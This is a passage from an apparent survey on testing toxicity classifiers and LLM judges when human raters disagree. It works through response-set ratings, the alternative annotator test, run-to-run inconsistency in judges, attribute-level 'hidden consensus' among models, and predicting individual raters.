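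The results show why an evaluator should keep track of which rater gave each label. When the researchers ignored rater identity for the social media comments, the majority-label test seemed to need only 500 labels instead of 2,500. Raters judged these comments in batches of 20. A strict rater raises the offensiveness ratings of all 20, so those labels carry less information than labels from 20 different people.

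Other studies suggest that about 20 raters are enough for many purposes. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that using more than 20 raters per item did little to improve estimates of how polarised the raters were. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained inference models on soft labels from 3 to 100 raters per item. Ten raters were enough for most of the improvement in predicting the share of raters who chose each answer, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divided people. These figures are for training data, and Kohli expects only the general pattern to hold for other tasks.

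An evaluator can meet both needs by dividing the labelling budget. With 4,000 labels, 2,000 comments could have one rater each and another 100 could have 20 raters each. The single labels would show how often people agree with the system across a wide range of comments, and the panels of 20 would show whether the system recognises the comments that raters disagree about.

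## How should an automated judge be tested when people disagree?

Before developers replace human raters with an LLM judge, they usually check how often it matches the ground-truth labels on items people have already rated. When the task is to compare two responses, they may drop the ties first. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) kept only pairs with a clear winner from ten benchmarks. That suited their aim of getting finer scores from judges, but such a test can't show how a judge handles responses that people find equally good.

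Testing a judge against majority labels hides disagreement between raters, just as it does for a toxicity classifier. It can also hide uncertainty within a single rater, who may find several answers reasonable but can record only one.

### When both answers are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply. For example, a rater might think the comment "Anyone who voted for this is a fool" could fairly be called either offensive or not offensive. In a response set they would tick both, but in a forced choice they must pick one.

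People and judges may break ties differently. Suppose a test has 100 comments. On 60, everyone finds only one answer reasonable. On the other 40, all the raters and both judges being tested find both answers reasonable. When people have to choose, most say "not offensive" on those 40, so that becomes the majority label. Judge A says "offensive" on all 40 and makes no mistakes on the other 60. Judge B breaks ties as most people do, but gives an answer that nobody finds reasonable on ten of the 60.

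| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 60% | 90% |
| Answers that people find reasonable | 100% | 90% |

A developer using the standard test would choose Judge B, even though only B ever gives an unreasonable answer. B is still the right choice for a site that removes every comment the judge calls offensive, because Judge A would remove 40 comments that most people would leave up if they had to choose. Judge A is better only if the developer also asks it for response sets when using it and has a separate rule for comments where both answers are reasonable.

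### How a view becomes a recorded answer

The same researchers set out a fuller model in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). It begins with each rater's stable response set, which contains the options that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The rater may overlook one of these options or wrongly include another, and must then choose a single answer from whatever set remains. For each item,

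$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters with each stable set, and $O$ gives the share who record each answer. The matrix $E$ contains the error probabilities, and $F$ contains the probabilities of choosing each option from a given set.

Suppose half of all raters would accept either "offensive" or "not offensive" as the label for a comment. Suppose also that one in ten of these raters overlooks "not offensive", and that those who consider both labels choose "offensive" 20% of the time.

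| Stage | Only "offensive" | Only "not offensive" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable sets | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After errors | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After the forced choice | 44% | 56% | n/a |

The majority label is "not offensive". Suppose a judge, asked many times, has the same stable sets as people and makes no errors, but breaks ties in favour of "offensive" 80% of the time. It will answer "offensive" in 30% + 40% = 70% of runs. Its most common answer contradicts the majority label, even though it treats each answer as reasonable just as often as people do.

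Comparing the full distributions of answers doesn't solve this problem, since 70/30 is also far from 44/56. A researcher also can't infer from the recorded answers which responses each person would accept. A 44/56 split would also occur if 44% of people accepted only "offensive" and 56% accepted only "not offensive". In the table, 80% of people have a stable set that includes "offensive", but here only 44% do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, even when raters make no errors, unless every possible response set has its own answer option. They therefore recommend adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

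The model assumes that all raters with the same response set for an item break ties at the same rates. But a cautious rater might flag every doubtful comment while another flags none. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for real raters.

Response sets, which let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, also change the question raters are answering. A rater who isn't offended by a comment may still tick "offensive" because someone else could reasonably be offended. Even if 80% of raters tick it, the comment may offend far fewer than 80% of readers.

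### How much worse is the judge that the usual test selects?

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the largest gap they found, judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

The earlier version describes the design in more detail. The researchers used eight models and about 200 items per task, and asked each model for forced choices and response sets ten times per item. They considered two uses for a judge. In content filtering, a good judge makes the same decisions as people about which outputs to block. In prevalence estimation, it correctly estimates how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. The researchers measured how much worse the selected judge did at each use than the best available one.

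The models differed greatly in how they chose between two answers they considered reasonable. When they called a news summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that they also considered "fluent" a reasonable answer ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. On this task, one measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge ranked highest by a standard agreement measure was also the best.

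The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody collected response sets from people. The researchers had only forced choices, so they assumed that some share of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different shares. When this share was below about 20% to 30%, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as the one based on response sets. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on this share, which the study didn't measure.

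The success of response sets is also partly a result of the study's design. The researchers used them both to select judges and to define the correct filtering decisions and prevalence estimates, so a measure based on the same sets had an advantage. Most of the tasks concerned inference, factual support or the quality of summaries and dialogue. Only one concerned toxicity, and for that task the researchers chose comments on which people had disagreed. The models are several generations old. Newer ones may break ties more like people do, but a developer would have to check.

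Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers who already have forced-choice data collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to estimate how people break ties. In their simulation, a sample of 100 paired ratings (200 according to the appendix) worked nearly as well as complete information. For developers who can't collect any new ratings, they recommend Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first. The main text recommends one order, but a caption in the appendix describes that order as performing poorly and the reverse as reliable.

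### Can a judge replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't need a correct label. It checks whether a model represents a group of raters about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three raters and around 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each rated the same 100 comments. The researcher first sets Ana's labels aside, then checks for each comment whether the judge or Ana agrees more closely with Ben and Carla. The judge is closer on 15 comments, Ana is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 80% of comments, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 85%.

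The judge is cheaper and faster than Ana, so it doesn't have to beat her. It only has to reliably trail her by less than a chosen margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 percentage points if the raters are experts and 10 if they are crowdworkers, whose time costs less. Here the judge is five points behind, with a standard error of about six. It would pass with the 20-point margin but not with the 10-point margin, since the true gap could easily be larger than ten. The researcher repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of the raters.

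Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets of text and images and found that models could replace human raters on some tasks but not others. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, so a pass applies only to the model, prompt and task tested.

The test's main advantage over a raw agreement score is that it accounts for human disagreement. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may be good enough if people agree with each other no more often than that. Rater equivalence makes a similar comparison but expresses the result as a number of raters.

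However, a judge can pass this test while ignoring a minority. Suppose three of ten raters always give the opposite answer to the other seven, and the judge always sides with the seven. If the researcher sets aside one of the seven, the judge and that rater each agree with six of the remaining nine. If it is one of the three, the judge agrees with seven of the remaining nine and the rater with only two. The judge therefore passes against all ten raters, including the three it always contradicts. It could replace one rater with little harm, but if it replaced all ten, the labels would no longer include the minority's view.

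### Can repeated answers represent different people?

An automated judge can give different answers to the same question, so a developer might hope to recover the range of human opinion by asking one judge many times. Girrbach and colleagues asked 12 models to rate responses to 5,000 prompts, collecting ten ratings of each response at a setting that allows some randomness. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

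A judge's answers vary between runs because the model samples its words, and this variation may not match the differences between people. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on one comment and 55 to 45 on another. A judge that gives its usual answer in 80% of runs on both would understate agreement on the first comment and overstate it on the second. Adding randomness would make its answers vary more, but wouldn't by itself make them vary most on the comments that divide people.

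How a developer counts ties can also change a test's result. When Llama 3 70B rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, it gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in another 42.5%. Its agreement was therefore 50% if ties counted as wrong and 93% if they counted as right. The preferences in this test came from GPT-4, so neither figure measures agreement with people.

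Girrbach and colleagues reduce these problems by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. If it gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4. This score doesn't change between runs and seldom ties with another. This method, or a similar one based on the probability of "yes", raised the average accuracy of judges on pairwise tests by up to five points. But the average hides how divided the probabilities are, because a model that gives equal probability to 1 and 9 gets the same score, 5, as one that is certain the answer is 5.

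To test whether a judge reproduces the range of human opinion, a developer needs many human ratings per item and a simple baseline for comparison. The baseline matters because always guessing one half would have beaten all six of Ruiz and colleagues' models on one of their questions about TikTok posts. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic profiles aren't a dependable way to reproduce that range.

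### Do different judges disagree as people do?

A panel of different models might represent a range of views better than repeated runs of one model. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied why models disagree by asking 21 of them to judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. Each model chose the better response and compared the pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers asked about each attribute separately and showed the responses in both orders, because some models favour whichever response they see first.

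The models often agreed on the attributes even when they chose different winners. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found that plan more insightful. Overall, two models agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus" and suggest that judges perceive responses similarly but weigh their qualities differently, much as raters in Narimanzadeh and colleagues' model give the same features different weights.

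The 85.9% figure overstates how much the models agree about what matters. It leaves out two models that strongly favoured responses in a particular position, and counts a comparison only if both models gave a definite answer that didn't change with the order of the responses. When models chose different winners, they agreed much less on several of the attributes that best predicted their choices. Agreement was 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, while chance would give 50%. If two models disagree about which response is factually accurate, at least one is probably mistaken, and different priorities can't explain the disagreement.

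There is better evidence that priorities matter too. Cao and colleagues estimated how strongly each attribute influenced each model's choices:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

Here $d_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. When the researchers estimated a model's weights from separate halves of the data, the two sets matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Weights from different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. Even when two models agreed on all the attributes they had both judged clearly, and had at least 20 of these in common, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 26% across the full collection.

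A small study with people found the same pattern. Seven raters judged 23 cases, 21 of which had divided the models. On those 21, pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the cases, and the raters made only 55 attribute comparisons, about two per case. The results show that people can agree about the qualities of two responses and still prefer different ones, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that a panel of models would divide in the same proportions as people, or for the same reasons.

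A developer can adjust a judge to a particular standard by changing the weight given to each attribute. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgements and learned new weights from the labels in each data source. Average agreement with unseen labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. But the sources' standards conflict, since longer responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. A judge tuned to either source would score lower on the other, so its score partly depends on whose preferences the developer chose.

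### Predicting a particular rater

If a judge is meant to represent different people, developers can test whether it predicts each person's answers. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters made 4,200 comparisons of AI responses, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Raters could prefer either response or choose "neutral". The researchers recorded how raters used the interface, including what they looked at and for how long. Afterwards, raters watched replays of their work and explained their reasoning aloud.

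Four language models then received one to eight examples of a rater's past judgements and predicted that rater's answers on 60 new pairs. Accuracy was up to 9.9 percentage points higher than when the same models judged the pairs without any information about the rater. The raters' spoken reasoning helped most, while the interface records often made predictions worse.

The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information. The researchers drew each rater's examples only once per combination, so luck may have contributed. The gain also doesn't prove that the models learned what makes each rater different, because a few examples might only teach a model what most raters prefer or how often they choose "neutral". A stricter test would check whether the predictions are more accurate than giving every rater the consensus answer.

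Raters' own inconsistency also limits how accurate any prediction can be. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with raters giving the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time. At that rate, even a model that correctly predicts every rater's usual answer will be right only 80% of the time. Without a retest, a developer can't tell whether a model that scores 70% could improve much.

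He and colleagues found that raters were harder to predict if they often disagreed with the consensus or often chose "neutral", particularly on helpfulness. Raters who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73), but only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The difficulty with dissenting raters matters more for evaluation, because a majority label already leaves out their views. Suppose a judge correctly predicts 90% of the answers of seven raters who usually agree with one another, and 40% of the answers of three who usually disagree with them. Its average accuracy is 75%, the same as a judge that is right 75% of the time for each of the ten. A developer can tell the two judges apart only by reporting accuracy separately for each rater, or at least for those who often disagree with the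 majority.
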